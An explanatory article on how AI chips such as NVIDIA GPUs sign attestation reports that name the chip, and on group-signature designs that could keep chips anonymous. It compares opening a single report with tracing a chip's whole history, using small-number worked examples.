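# Opening one AI chip report versus tracing the chip's whole history

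## What does an AI chip's report say, and does it name the chip?

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run large AI models. Recent ones can produce a signed statement, called a chip report, that gives details such as the chip's model, the firmware it started with and the state of its security features. Engineers call this procedure remote attestation. The verifier is the party that receives and checks the report, and the operator is the company or state body that runs the chip. Verifiers may keep the reports they receive, building up an archive over the months.

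Cloud customers use chip reports to check that a rented GPU is genuine before they send it confidential data. AI governance researchers also hope to use them to check whether companies and states follow rules on AI development. In both settings, a report will eventually look wrong. If every report names its chip, the verifier can read the name. But cryptographers also know how to build reports that prove a genuine chip produced them while hiding which one. An authority then has to decide whether to uncover only which chip signed the suspicious report (opening) or every report that the same chip has produced (tracing).

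The AI chips in use today sign their reports under identities that name the chip, so nobody has to decide whether to open one report or trace the chip's whole history. The designs that keep a chip anonymous come from cryptography and from other kinds of device.

### From the fused key to the checked report

A digital signature needs two keys. The private key stays inside the chip and makes signatures, while the public key lets anyone check them. A valid signature by itself shows only that some key signed the message (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). The chip's maker therefore vouches for the key with a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a real chip.

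According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, NVIDIA fuses a different secret, the Device Identity Key, into each GPU's hardware and issues a matching Device Identity Certificate. A chain of certificates links the device's certificate to NVIDIA's own root certificate, which verifiers already trust.

When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone changes the code. It combines these hashes with its fused secret to derive another key pair, the Attestation Key, and signs the public half with its identity key. A change in the measured firmware should therefore produce a new Attestation Key, but the identity key stays the same.

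The verifier first sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. *RFC 9711*, the internet standard for attestation messages by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, requires the nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness. The GPU puts the nonce into its report next to the measurements and signs the whole report with the attestation key. Without the nonce, an operator could record a good report in January, alter the firmware in February and keep sending the January report.

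The last step is to check the report. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a confidential computing system that spans ordinary processors and GPUs, sets out how this works for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The verifier follows the certificates to NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It checks the report's signature, then compares each measurement with a reference value for known good firmware. If all of them match, it takes the GPU to be in the expected state.

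A pass means that a device holding a certified key booted firmware that the verifier recognises. It is reliable only if the key stays secret, since anyone who extracted the secret fused into the chip could sign any measurements they liked. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in the company's attestation results, includes the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, secure boot, the debug setting, the outcome of the measurement comparison and the status of the certificates. No field describes what the chip has been computing. Reports that would show, for example, that a chip took part in a training run of a certain size have only been proposed so far.

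### Where the name is

Each GPU has a unique identity key, and the verifier needs that key's certificate to check anything, so the evidence identifies the chip before anyone reads the individual fields.

The name also appears in the result. Many verifiers send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which checks it for them and returns a signed token. NVIDIA lists "ueid", short for Universal Entity ID, among the token's fields. The list doesn't explain the field further, but in the standard, Lundblade and colleagues describe the ueid as akin to a serial number. It identifies one manufactured item, never a model or class of items. No two products should share a ueid, and it must not change during the life of the device.

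In the privacy notice for its attestation service, NVIDIA says it collects IP addresses, the device's unique identity and "device certificates that uniquely identify your GPU". It says it uses the data for providing the service, security, debugging and troubleshooting, and it promises to delete the data once it is no longer needed for those purposes. The notice doesn't give a retention period in days, so an outsider cannot tell how far back any archive at NVIDIA would go.

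Data can still reach NVIDIA when an operator uses another company's verifier. Intel's competing service, Trust Authority, checks the main processor's evidence but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, with details for each, and a request covering several would also show which chips an operator submitted together.

The standard does allow more privacy. It makes no field compulsory, not even the ueid, and a device can instead carry a semipermanent identifier, which may change when the device gets a new owner or goes through a factory reset. To protect privacy, a verifier may also alter what it passes on. It could strip the ueid from the token, so that the customer who relies on the token would never learn which chip it concerned. The verifier would still know, because the certificates identify the chip. This privacy therefore depends on trusting the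 verifier to keep the chip's identity secret, which may be enough between a cloud company and its customer but is hardly enough between rival governments.

So anyone who holds an archive of today's reports can already trace every chip in it by sorting the reports by identifier. They don't need a special secret or an authority's permission.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has since built Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for data centres, on top of this system, mainly to identify chips. In the post announcing its general availability, NVIDIA describes a small program that operators install on their servers to stream data on the GPUs' power, temperature, utilisation and faults to NVIDIA's cloud. The program also collects signed evidence from the GPU and sends it to the attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand. The program is open source and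 cannot change the machine's settings, and the service is free. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates the post to 11 May 2026, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the release two days later.

At its general release, Fleet Intelligence supported three generations of GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offered attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper GPUs can attest, as the procedure above shows, but the service did not use that ability. This matters for reading NVIDIA's figures, because some GPUs that the service covers do not prove their identity with a signature.

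The release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* mention GPU identifiers, serial numbers and locations. An operator can request an inventory report as a document signed with an NVIDIA certificate, not by the chips themselves.

Participation was voluntary through most of 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to have official NVIDIA partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power. NVIDIA said the requirement is meant to combat smuggling and diversion by letting customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau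 of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. It said over 100,000 data centre GPUs were under Fleet Intelligence.

In its announcement, NVIDIA gives no start date for the requirement and does not define a neocloud. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties. It is also unclear who will do the verifying. NVIDIA describes customers verifying their own products, while TechRadar understands the tool to let NVIDIA verify them. Who verifies them determines who ends up with the archive. Tom's Hardware had reported earlier in the month that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

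The attestation standard defines a field for geographic position, but NVIDIA's list of GPU fields doesn't include one. The signed report can therefore establish which chip produced it, but the chip's location has to be measured another way. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA had developed a method by December 2025 that estimates a GPU's location from its telemetry and network delays. It is unknown whether auditors will rely on this method.

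### Why anyone would want the name left out

An anonymous report would be nearly useless for catching smugglers. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still there needs a report that identifies that chip. A report showing only that some genuine chip is running approved firmware somewhere does not help. Any argument for anonymity has to be based on other uses, where the verifier needs to know whether a rule holds but not which chip demonstrates it.

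Reports that name the chip reveal information about its operator even when every report is in order. A verifier who keeps an archive of them can count the operator's chips and track the fleet's growth. The verifier can also see which machines stopped reporting in a given week, how quickly the operator installs updates, and perhaps which chips moved to another site. A competitor would pay for some of this information. If a state runs AI chips in a military or intelligence programme, a rival with the same archive would have an inventory of the state's strategic equipment, updated with each new report.

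Proposals for verifying AI agreements take this sort of worry seriously, though they mostly apply it to something else. In *Part II* of a three-part study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a processor beside the AI chip checks the chip's use against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that shows tampering. They say cloud companies might serve as trusted intermediaries under domestic regulation, but for international agreements there may be no one all parties would trust with deep visibility into their AI programmes. Their design goals therefore include proving compliance without disclosing sensitive details, and hardware free of surveillance backdoors. Gloria Z similarly argues that verification need not mean mass surveillance, and counts the loss of personal privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail.

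These arguments are mainly about keeping models, code and users' data secret. Gloria Z describes an attestation key that the vendor certifies as uniquely identifying the chip, and treats this as part of what makes the system trustworthy. Hiding which chip signed the report is a natural extension of the point about deep visibility, since a party that will not show a rival its training code is unlikely to want the rival to track its individual chips. But one can accept the original argument without this extension.

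Commercial operators may care less about anonymity than this reasoning suggests. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia, who complains that new US export rules put honest customers through another layer of compliance. He was happy to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it would help his customers get approved for GPUs. He objected to delay, but did not seem troubled by being identified. One executive's view is thin evidence, but it fits the general picture that firms will accept a good deal of tracking in return for scarce chips. Demand for anonymity is more likely to come from states and from operators who must report to someone they regard as an adversary.

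### Group signatures

The crude way to hide which chip signed a report is to put the same private key into every chip, so that all signatures look alike. But a thief who extracts the key from one chip can forge reports from all of them, and if the maker revokes that key, reports from the uncompromised chips will be rejected too.

A group signature lets a chip sign a report without revealing which chip it is to whoever checks the signature. Cryptographers have studied such schemes since the early 1990s, and the basic version has four roles. The issuer decides who belongs to the group and gives each member a different secret credential. For AI chips, the natural issuer would be the manufacturer, which already certifies each chip's key. The signer is the chip, which attaches to its report a proof that it holds a valid credential, without showing the credential. The verifier checks that proof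 against a single public key for the whole group and learns that some member signed this exact report, including its nonce and measurements. The verifier cannot tell from the signatures alone which member signed, or whether two reports came from the same member.

The opening authority holds a separate key that can identify the signer of a given report, usually because the chip includes its encrypted identity in the signature. This authority might be a regulator, a court, or several parties who each hold a share of the key, so that none of them can open a report alone. Keeping the authority separate from the issuer protects the operator's privacy from the manufacturer as well as from everyone else. If the manufacturer held both roles, it could identify the signer of any report it received.

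Opening works on one report at a time. Some schemes also provide a tracing trapdoor, a chip-specific secret that lets its holder recognise that chip's reports and no others.

Anonymity makes it harder for the verifier to count chips, which is possible when each report names its chip. With plain group signatures, 250 reports might come from 250 chips or from one chip that signed 250 times, and a scheme needs an extra mechanism to tell these cases apart.

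The protection is also limited to the signature. If a report arrives from an operator's usual network address, the verifier can guess where it came from, and a rare combination of firmware and driver versions could single out a chip nearly as well as a serial number. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying individual GPUs by small differences in their timing, building on earlier work that had already told devices apart this way. This requires running a test program on the GPU, so a verifier that only receives reports could not do it, but a tenant who rents the chip perhaps could.

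### An invented example: 10,000 chips

To compare opening with tracing, suppose that one group contains 10,000 AI chips, run by 40 operators with 250 chips each. Every chip sends one report a day to each of four verifiers, about as often as Fleet Intelligence runs its integrity checks. The verifiers keep everything for 365 days. This hypothetical fleet is a tenth of the size that NVIDIA gives for Fleet Intelligence.

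After a year the archive holds 10,000 × 4 × 365 = 14,600,000 reports, which divide up as follows.

| Reports in the archive | Number |
|---|---|
| All chips, all verifiers | 14,600,000 |
| All chips, one verifier | 3,650,000 |
| One operator's 250 chips, all verifiers | 365,000 |
| One chip, all verifiers | 1,460 |
| One chip, one verifier | 365 |

If the chips signed reports the way NVIDIA's GPUs do now, the verifiers could sort all 14,600,000 reports by chip without asking anyone. With a group signature they can't, because it shows only that one of the 10,000 chips signed the report. It doesn't narrow down the 40 operators either. If each operator had its own group, a valid signature would identify the operator but not which of its 250 chips signed.

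Suppose one report looks suspicious. If the authority opens it, the authority learns which chip signed that report, and the other 14,599,999 stay anonymous. If the authority instead traces the chip through the whole archive, it identifies 1,460 reports, including the suspicious one, provided that all four verifiers hand over what they have kept. Unless something limits the trapdoor, the authority will also identify the four new reports the chip sends each day afterward.

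## What comes out when a single report is opened?

Opening relies on the encrypted identity that a chip includes in each group signature. The steps below come from published schemes, with an AI chip in the signer's place.

### How the authority recovers the name

When a chip joins the group, the issuer gives it a certificate containing a unique number A and records A beside the chip's name in an enrolment list. The opening authority chooses a secret number x and publishes y = g^x, where g is a public number. The arithmetic is modular, so after each step one divides by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. When the modulus is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to compute x from y.

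For each report, the chip picks a new random number r and computes two values:

T1 = A · y^r

T2 = g^r

Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung, in *Traceable Signatures*, put this pair into every signature of their scheme. The factor y^r hides A, and someone who sees only the pair cannot remove it. The authority can, because raising T2 to the power x gives g^(rx), which is the same number as y^r. So it computes

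A = T1 / T2^x

and looks A up in the enrolment list.

An example with small numbers shows that this works. Let the modulus be 23, g = 2 and x = 6. The authority publishes y = 2^6 mod 23 = 18. A chip with A = 13 picks r = 4. Since 18^4 mod 23 = 4, the chip computes T1 = 13 × 4 mod 23 = 6 and T2 = 2^4 mod 23 = 16. The report contains the pair (6, 16). To open it, the authority computes 16^6 mod 23 = 4 and divides 6 by 4. Dividing by 4 modulo 23 means multiplying by 6, because 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. The authority gets 6 × 6 mod 23 = 13 and finds 13 in the list.

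If the same chip picks r = 9 for its next report, that report carries (18, 6). A verifier sees nothing in common between (6, 16) and (18, 6), but the authority's x = 6 turns both of them into 13. (With a modulus this small, anyone could find x by trying every possibility.)

A dishonest operator might try to make the chip encrypt a random number, or the A of somebody else's chip. Each signature therefore includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The chip proves that it holds the secrets belonging to a valid certificate, that the pair encrypts the A from that certificate, and that it used the same r for both values. It mixes the text of the report into the proof, so nobody can move the proof to a different report. The verifier checks the proof when the report arrives, before anyone opens it. Otherwise, the operators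 with the most to hide could send reports that passed every other check but did not identify a chip when opened.

The issuer knows A but can't use it to sign reports in a chip's name, because in Kiayias and colleagues' scheme each member contributes a secret to its certificate that the issuer never learns. An AI chip would have to generate that secret itself. If the maker fused the secret into the chip, as NVIDIA does with its identity keys, and kept a copy, it could sign reports in the chip's name.

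The encryption the scheme needs also depends on who may ask for an opening. Kiayias and colleagues treat opening as an internal operation, so in their security analysis an attacker never gets to submit reports and see the names that come back. A regulator that opened reports at the request of verifiers might give an attacker that ability. They note that the scheme would then need stronger encryption that stays secure even when an attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted.

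### Proof of correct opening

An operator accused because of an opened report cannot repeat the calculation, because it doesn't have x. The authority cannot show the calculation without revealing x, which would let anyone who learned it open every other report. Without further proof, the operator and any court have to trust that the authority has given the right name.

Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, in *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, describe the usual remedy. The opening algorithm returns a proof along with the name, and anyone can run a separate algorithm, called Judge, to check it. In the small example, the authority claims that T2^x is 4, so it has to show that one secret exponent turns 2 into 18 (its public key) and also turns 16 into 4. It can do this without revealing that the exponent is 6:

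1. The authority picks a random secret, say 8, and publishes 2^8 and 16^8, which leave 3 and 12.
2. It hashes these values, together with the claim, to get a challenge it could not choose freely, say 2.
3. It publishes the answer 8 − 2 × 6 = −4. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so −4 amounts to 7.
4. Anyone can now check that 2^7 × 18^2 leaves 3 and that 16^7 × 4^2 leaves 12.

The random 8 hides the 6. An authority that named the wrong chip could pass both checks only by getting a lucky challenge, which practically never happens at realistic sizes.

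In the standard security model, the issuer and the opening authority cannot produce a report and an accepted proof that attributes the report to an honest chip that did not sign it, even if they work together. Cryptographers call this property non-frameability.

Non-frameability protects a chip from false blame, but Sakai and colleagues found that it does not stop a dishonest member from claiming somebody else's signature. They showed that in the most efficient scheme of the time, a member could forge a proof that it had signed another member's report. One abuse they describe is "proxy confession", in which the real signer persuades or intimidates another member into taking the blame. An operator of AI chips could do this with little loss by using a chip it was about to scrap to claim a report from a chip in a secret facility. A court would then have two accepted proofs naming two different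 chips. The remedy is a further requirement, opening soundness, under which nobody can produce accepted proofs that tie one report to two different signers. Sakai and colleagues met this requirement with a fairly simple change to the existing scheme.

The opening authority may be dishonest. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025), in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures*, constructed a scheme that meets the classical security definitions but lets a malicious opener produce valid signatures that belong to no enrolled member, even though the issuer is honest. With AI chips, such an opener could produce valid reports from chips that do not exist. They built the scheme to expose a gap in the definitions, so it is not evidence that other schemes share the flaw. Still, a treaty body could not rely on a security proof under the older definitions alone. It would also want opening-unforgeability, the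 paper's term for a property that rules out accepted openings that name a member who never joined.

### What the name establishes

With a sound proof attached, an opening establishes that the key enrolled for this chip signed this report. It does not establish who was using the chip, because the operator may have rented it to a customer or an intruder may have been running it. It also doesn't identify the operator. The enrolment list connects A to a chip, but only sales records or a register of owners connects the chip to a company, and those records name the wrong company if smugglers have moved the chip.

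Opening a report also doesn't show that the signature came from the chip itself. People have extracted signing keys from secure hardware, and signatures made with a copied key are indistinguishable from the chip's own. If someone used a copied key to sign a report on another machine, the authority would open it and find the name of a chip that didn't produce it.

In *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003), Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi require that if several members pool their secret keys, any valid signature they create must open to some member of the pool, but not necessarily to the one who signed. If an operator extracted the keys of all its 250 chips and ran them on one machine, opening a report would still identify the operator, but the chip it named would be little evidence of which hardware produced the report.

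Opening one report also doesn't reveal what else the chip signed. Knowing that A = 13 doesn't help anyone identify the chip's other reports, since each one masks 13 with a different random factor. The authority would have to open those reports too, unless the scheme provides a tracing trapdoor for each chip.

### One key for the whole archive

The main weakness of opening is that the key x used to open one report can open any report from any chip, and nothing in the mathematics limits its use to cases of suspicion. Libert and Joye write in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model* that group members have no privacy at all against the opening authority.

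The example fleet produces 14,600,000 reports a year. If opening one took a millisecond, the authority could open them all in about four hours. Opening a report doesn't involve the chip, so no operator would notice. A thief who copied x could also open every report in the archive, including those signed years before the theft.

Splitting x among several parties makes secret use harder. But as Libert and Joye point out, the parties must then run a joint procedure for each signature they open, which becomes a bottleneck when there are many. Splitting the key also limits who can open reports, but not which reports they can open. If enough of the holders agree, or come under pressure from the same government, the whole archive can be read. Two other designs limit which reports can be opened.

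### A token for each message

In message-dependent opening, the opener can identify who signed a message only after an authority called the admitter approves that message by releasing a token for it. With the token, the opener can open every signature on that message, whoever made it, without contacting the admitter again, but can't open signatures on any other message. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019) gives the formal definitions and several constructions.

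The general construction hides the signer's identity by multiplying it by two factors. The opener can compute one of them from its own secret key. The signer produces the other with identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key and an authority can work out the matching private key later. Here the text is the message and the private key is the token. In the small example, the chip might hide 13 by computing 13 × 4 × 9 = 468, which leaves 8. The opener can remove the 4 to get 2, but needs the 9 to recover 13. The admitter can provide the 9 but cannot remove the 4.

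Emura and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car park where drivers sign the date as they enter. After a murder in the car park, the admitter releases a token for that day, and the opener learns who was there. Drivers who came only on other days stay anonymous. If several people shared the opening key instead, they would have to cooperate separately to identify each driver.

*Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening Directly Imply Timed-Release Encryption* (Imura and Emura, 2025) proves that even someone who holds the opener's secret key cannot forge a token permitting an opening, as long as the scheme meets the usual definition of anonymity against the opener. To address the admitter's honesty, *On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Watanabe and Emura, 2026) defines the conditions under which anyone can check that a token works for opening,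 and shows that three existing schemes meet them. Because a token identifies nobody without the opener's key, an admitter could publish each one it releases to let operators see which messages had become openable, though it could still secretly give the opener an unpublished token.

The admitter can also erase its secret once it expects to approve no more messages. The opener keeps the tokens it already has, but nobody can create new ones.

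The two authorities still have to stay independent of each other, since together they can open every report. The setup is also a weak point, because Emura and colleagues assume that someone honestly generates the opener's key, the admitter's key and the members' signing keys, and they leave dishonest setups to later work. Rival states would have trouble agreeing on who should generate these keys.

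Signature size is less of an obstacle. Emura and colleagues' most compact scheme has signatures of 3,636 bits (about 455 bytes) at 80-bit security, which is low by current standards. Libert and Joye's scheme avoids an idealised assumption about hash functions that the compact scheme relies on, and its signatures are 68 kilobytes for a group of a million members at 128-bit security. Even at that size, a year of reports from the example fleet would fill about one terabyte.

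Whether the tokens protect operators of AI chips depends on what counts as the message. Suppose all 10,000 chips run firmware version 7 for 30 days and send 1,200,000 reports, all listing version 7. A verifier has reason to think one report is false, and the admitter agrees to release a token. The table shows how many reports the opener could then open.

| What the token is tied to | Reports that one token makes openable |
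|---|---|
| The whole report, including its nonce | 1 |
| Firmware version, date and verifier | 10,000 |
| Firmware version and date | 40,000 |
| Firmware version only | 1,200,000 |

Each chip report contains a fresh nonce, so no two are the same message. If the chips signed whole reports in the scheme as published, each token would open only one report. The admitter would have to approve every opening separately, so the scheme would lose its special advantage of one approval covering many signatures. It would then work much like an opening key split between two parties.

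To get that advantage back, a designer would have to adapt the scheme so that the token covers only certain fields, but the token could then open too many reports. If it were tied to the firmware version alone, suspicion about one report would let the opener identify the signers of all 1,200,000 reports, only 120 of which came from the suspect chip. This would be reasonable if version 7 itself were the problem, for example if someone had found a backdoor in it and the authority needed to find every chip running it. When only one report is in doubt, it is far too broad and exposes operators whom nobody suspects.

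### A rule applied at signing

With message-dependent opening, the decision whether a report can be opened is made after the report exists. In *Bifurcated Signatures* (Libert, Nguyen and colleagues, EUROCRYPT 2021), the signer settles this while signing, by applying a public rule. The rule is a predicate, a function that returns 0 or 1, and its inputs are the message, the signer's identity and an extra piece of private information called the witness. If it returns 0, the opening authority can identify the signer. If it returns 1, the signature stays anonymous even against someone who holds all the authorities' keys and has unlimited computing power.

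To sign, a member encrypts (1 − P) × identity under the opening authority's key, where P is the value of the predicate. The encrypted value is the identity when P is 0 and a string of zeros when P is 1. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the member evaluated the predicate correctly and encrypted the resulting value. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two a signature contains. The signer knows the rule and its result beforehand, so it can decline to sign a report that would be traceable.

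Libert and colleagues are thinking of payments, where the rule might make transfers above a certain amount between two countries traceable and leave smaller ones anonymous. The amount would be the witness, known only to the payer and the payee. Their scheme alone does not force the signer to supply the true amount, but other parts of a payment system can tie the witness to the money that actually moves. A similar rule for AI chips could make a report traceable when the chip had done more than a certain amount of computation, while keeping the exact figure private. The designers would need tamper-resistant hardware to supply that figure, because an operator who could choose it could also choose whether its reports were traceable.

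Permanent anonymity also depends on an honest setup. To prove the scheme secure, Libert and colleagues use a second way of generating its public parameters, which produces a secret that reveals the signer behind every signature. No efficient test can distinguish these parameters from the real ones, so a dishonest party in charge of the setup could use them to identify every signer without anyone noticing. The design is also a long way from use in a chip. Libert and colleagues describe the version built on lattices, a kind of mathematics that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers, as only a first feasibility result, though they offer a more efficient version for simpler predicates.

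Much depends on the choice of rule. The predicate can ignore the nonce, but a rule that looks only at the firmware version has to treat all 1,200,000 reports that state version 7 alike. If version 7 is on the approved list and the rule makes approved versions anonymous, nobody can open the false report or any of the others. If someone discovered a backdoor in version 7 a month later, the authority could change the rule for new reports, but those already in the archive would stay closed. If the rule makes version 7 traceable instead, the authority can open all 1,200,000 without asking an admitter, as with an ordinary opening key.

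The rule can make finer distinctions if it also uses the credential. For example, it could make reports traceable only when they come from chips exported under a special licence. If one operator's 250 chips fell into that class, the authority could open their 30,000 reports but none of the other 1,170,000, even though all of them state the same version. This works when the authority can foresee what it will suspect and write that into the rule. If the false report came from one of the other 9,750 chips, its signer would stay unknown.

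## How can all of one chip's reports be found without opening everyone else's?

Once the authority has opened the suspicious report, it knows which chip signed it and will probably want to see that chip's other reports. If it can only open reports, it can't tell in advance which ones those are, so it has to open all 14,600,000 in the archive to find the 1,460 that chip signed. In doing so, it also learns which unsuspected chips signed the other 14,598,540.

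Kiayias and colleagues posed this problem in 2004. They objected that opening every signature to find one member's would take away the privacy of law-abiding members. It would also require whoever holds the opening key to open every signature in the system, wherever it was stored. Message-dependent opening doesn't help, because a token selects reports by content, not by signer. A rule applied at signing could single out one chip, but only if the authority already suspected it before the chip signed.

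Their solution was the traceable signature, a group signature in which each member also has a tracing trapdoor.

### Reveal and Trace

When a chip joins the group, the issuer picks a random number x_i for it and builds it into the chip's certificate. The chip and the issuer both keep x_i, which is the tracing trapdoor.

For each report, the chip picks a new random number k and computes two values:

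T5 = g^k

T4 = g^(k·x_i)

The pair (T4, T5) is the report's tag. The zero-knowledge proof in the signature also shows that T4 equals T5 raised to the x_i in the chip's certificate, so a dishonest operator can't get a made-up tag past the verifier.

Tracing takes two steps. In Reveal, the issuer looks up the suspect chip in its enrolment records and releases x_i to one or more tracing agents. In Trace, an agent takes a report, raises its T5 to the power x_i and compares the result with T4. If the suspect chip signed the report, the two values are equal, because (g^k)^(x_i) = g^(k·x_i). The agent doesn't need k, and the chip can delete it after signing.

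A full signature in the scheme contains seven such values. T1 and T2 are the encrypted identity used for opening, T3 helps prove that everything belongs to one certificate, and T6 and T7 let the chip claim the report later.

Ge and Tate's *Traceable Signature* (2006) describes the normal order of an investigation. The opening authority opens a suspicious signature, the group manager releases the trapdoor that goes with the opened certificate, and the agents trace. But Reveal needs only a name, so an investigation can also begin without a suspicious report. If customs officers seized a smuggled chip and read its serial number, the issuer could release the trapdoor straight away and the agents could find all the chip's reports.

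### A trace with small numbers

With modulus 23 and g = 2 again, suppose chip A has the trapdoor 3 and chip B has the trapdoor 7. For its first report, chip A picks k = 5 and computes T5 = 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23, and T4 = 2^15, which is 16 modulo 23. For its second report, it picks k = 4 and gets T5 = 16 and T4 = 2. Chip B picks k = 2 and gets T5 = 4 and T4 = 8.

An agent who receives one of the trapdoors raises each T5 to that power and checks whether the result equals T4.

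| Report | T5 | T4 | T5^3 (chip A's trapdoor) | T5^7 (chip B's trapdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A, first | 9 | 16 | 16, match | 4, no match |
| Chip A, second | 16 | 2 | 2, match | 18, no match |
| Chip B | 4 | 8 | 18, no match | 8, match |

To a verifier without a trapdoor, chip A's tags (9, 16) and (16, 2) look unrelated. To link them, the verifier would have to work out whether the power that turns 9 into 16 also turns 16 into 2. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with large numbers. The scheme's anonymity depends on the assumption that no practical way exists, which cryptographers call the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption.

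The toy version has only 11 trapdoors, so in a group of 10,000 chips hundreds would share each one. In the real scheme, trapdoors come from a range far too large to search. The modulus is the product of two large primes, and the calculations use only numbers that are squares modulo that product. Only the issuer knows the primes, so nobody else can tell after how many steps the powers repeat.

### What the tracing agents can do

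Trace needs only x_i and a report, so many agents can work at the same time without exchanging anything. In the example fleet, each of the four verifiers could search its own archive without moving any reports. Each would test 3,650,000 reports and find 365 matches, which would take about an hour at a millisecond per test.

The four searches take about four hours of computing in total, the same as the earlier estimate for opening the whole archive, so tracing saves little computation in this example. But it allows four verifiers to do the work, because the issuer can give them x_i, whereas it would never give them the opening key.

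It also limits what an agent learns about each report to whether the suspect signed it. If the suspect did not, the agent cannot tell which of the other 9,999 chips did.

The agents don't have to know the suspect's name either. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) describes an earlier tag system in which an authority publishes a trapdoor that links all of one user's tags without revealing who the user is. A regulator could likewise ask verifiers to find all reports that match a given number, without naming the chip during the investigation. The content of the reports might still reveal the operator's identity.

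Ge and Tate made the scheme more efficient. They noticed that certificates in an older group signature scheme already contained a number that could serve as a trapdoor, so the issuer did not need to add one. They also replaced T5 with a number the chip gets by hashing a label, which is much quicker than computing g^k.

A variant by Chow, which Libert and Yung describe in *Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model*, speeds up the search. The agent uses the trapdoor to recompute the tags that the suspect's signatures must contain and sends them to whoever holds the signatures. In the example, the verifiers would look up 1,460 tags without seeing the trapdoor. Anonymity is weaker, though, because the security proof covers only attackers who see up to a fixed number of signatures from each honest member. A chip that reports every day for years could exceed that number unless the designers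 set it high enough at the start.

### Why a trapdoor cannot sign reports

An agent who holds chip A's trapdoor can easily make a tag that passes the test. It could pick k = 3, compute 2^3 = 8 and 8^3 = 512, which leaves 6, and present the tag (8, 6). But a valid report also needs a proof that the signer holds a whole certificate. In the scheme by Kiayias and colleagues, a certificate consists of the enrolment number A, a prime number e, the trapdoor x_i and another secret x'_i, and these four numbers satisfy

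A^e = a0 · a^(x_i) · b^(x'_i)

where a0, a and b are public. The agent has only x_i.

The only secret the issuer lacks is x'_i, and without it the issuer cannot sign in the chip's name. When the chip joins, the two run a protocol that generates x'_i at random. The chip learns x'_i, but the issuer sees only b^(x'_i) and cannot work out x'_i from it.

Agents still have to check that each report is valid before testing its tag. Otherwise anyone with a copy of the trapdoor could add fake reports to an archive, and the agents would attribute them to the suspect.

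### What the security definitions guarantee

Kiayias and colleagues define security by describing attacks that must fail except with negligible probability.

In a misidentification attack, the attacker controls some members, watches others sign and can obtain tracing trapdoors, but does not have the issuer's keys. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature that either doesn't open to any member it controls or doesn't trace to any of them. If the scheme is secure against this attack, an operator who had extracted the keys of all its 250 chips could not produce a valid report that none of the 250 trapdoors would match.

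The definition doesn't specify which of the 250 trapdoors has to match, so on its own it would permit a report that opened to one of the operator's chips and traced to another. The scheme prevents this because the proof ties the encrypted identity and the tag to the same certificate. But if the operator moved the extracted keys between machines, tracing one key would mix the reports of several machines and leave gaps in each machine's history.

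In the anonymity attack, the attacker picks two members it doesn't control, receives a signature from one of them and has to guess which one signed. It may collect everyone else's trapdoors. In the example, an attacker with 9,998 trapdoors would do no better than a coin toss at telling which of the last two chips had signed. Releasing a suspect's trapdoor therefore doesn't weaken the anonymity of other chips' signatures.

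The game excludes the chip whose trapdoor the issuer has released, so that chip has no guarantee under the definition, even for reports it signed years earlier. The game also excludes the issuer, who can identify anyone.

Security against framing extends non-frameability to tracing. Even an issuer that uses all its keys can't make a signature that traces to an honest member who never signed it, as long as that member's x'_i stays secret. So a state that suspected the treaty body was hostile could still be fairly sure that nobody had planted reports in its chips' histories.

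The framing definition assumes that agents receive the right trapdoor, but Reveal returns a number without any proof that it belongs to the named chip. A dishonest issuer could hand over chip B's trapdoor and say it was chip A's, and the agents would then attribute chip B's reports to chip A. If the investigation began with an opened report, the agents can check that the trapdoor matches it, because the authority has already proved that chip A signed that report. The seized chip has no opened report to compare, so a court would need other evidence that the trapdoor is genuine.

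### A trapdoor without a date or an addressee

The test T5^(x_i) = T4 uses neither the report's date nor the verifier's name. Anyone who copies x_i can therefore test every report the chip has ever signed or will sign, whichever verifier received it, which is the main drawback of the scheme.

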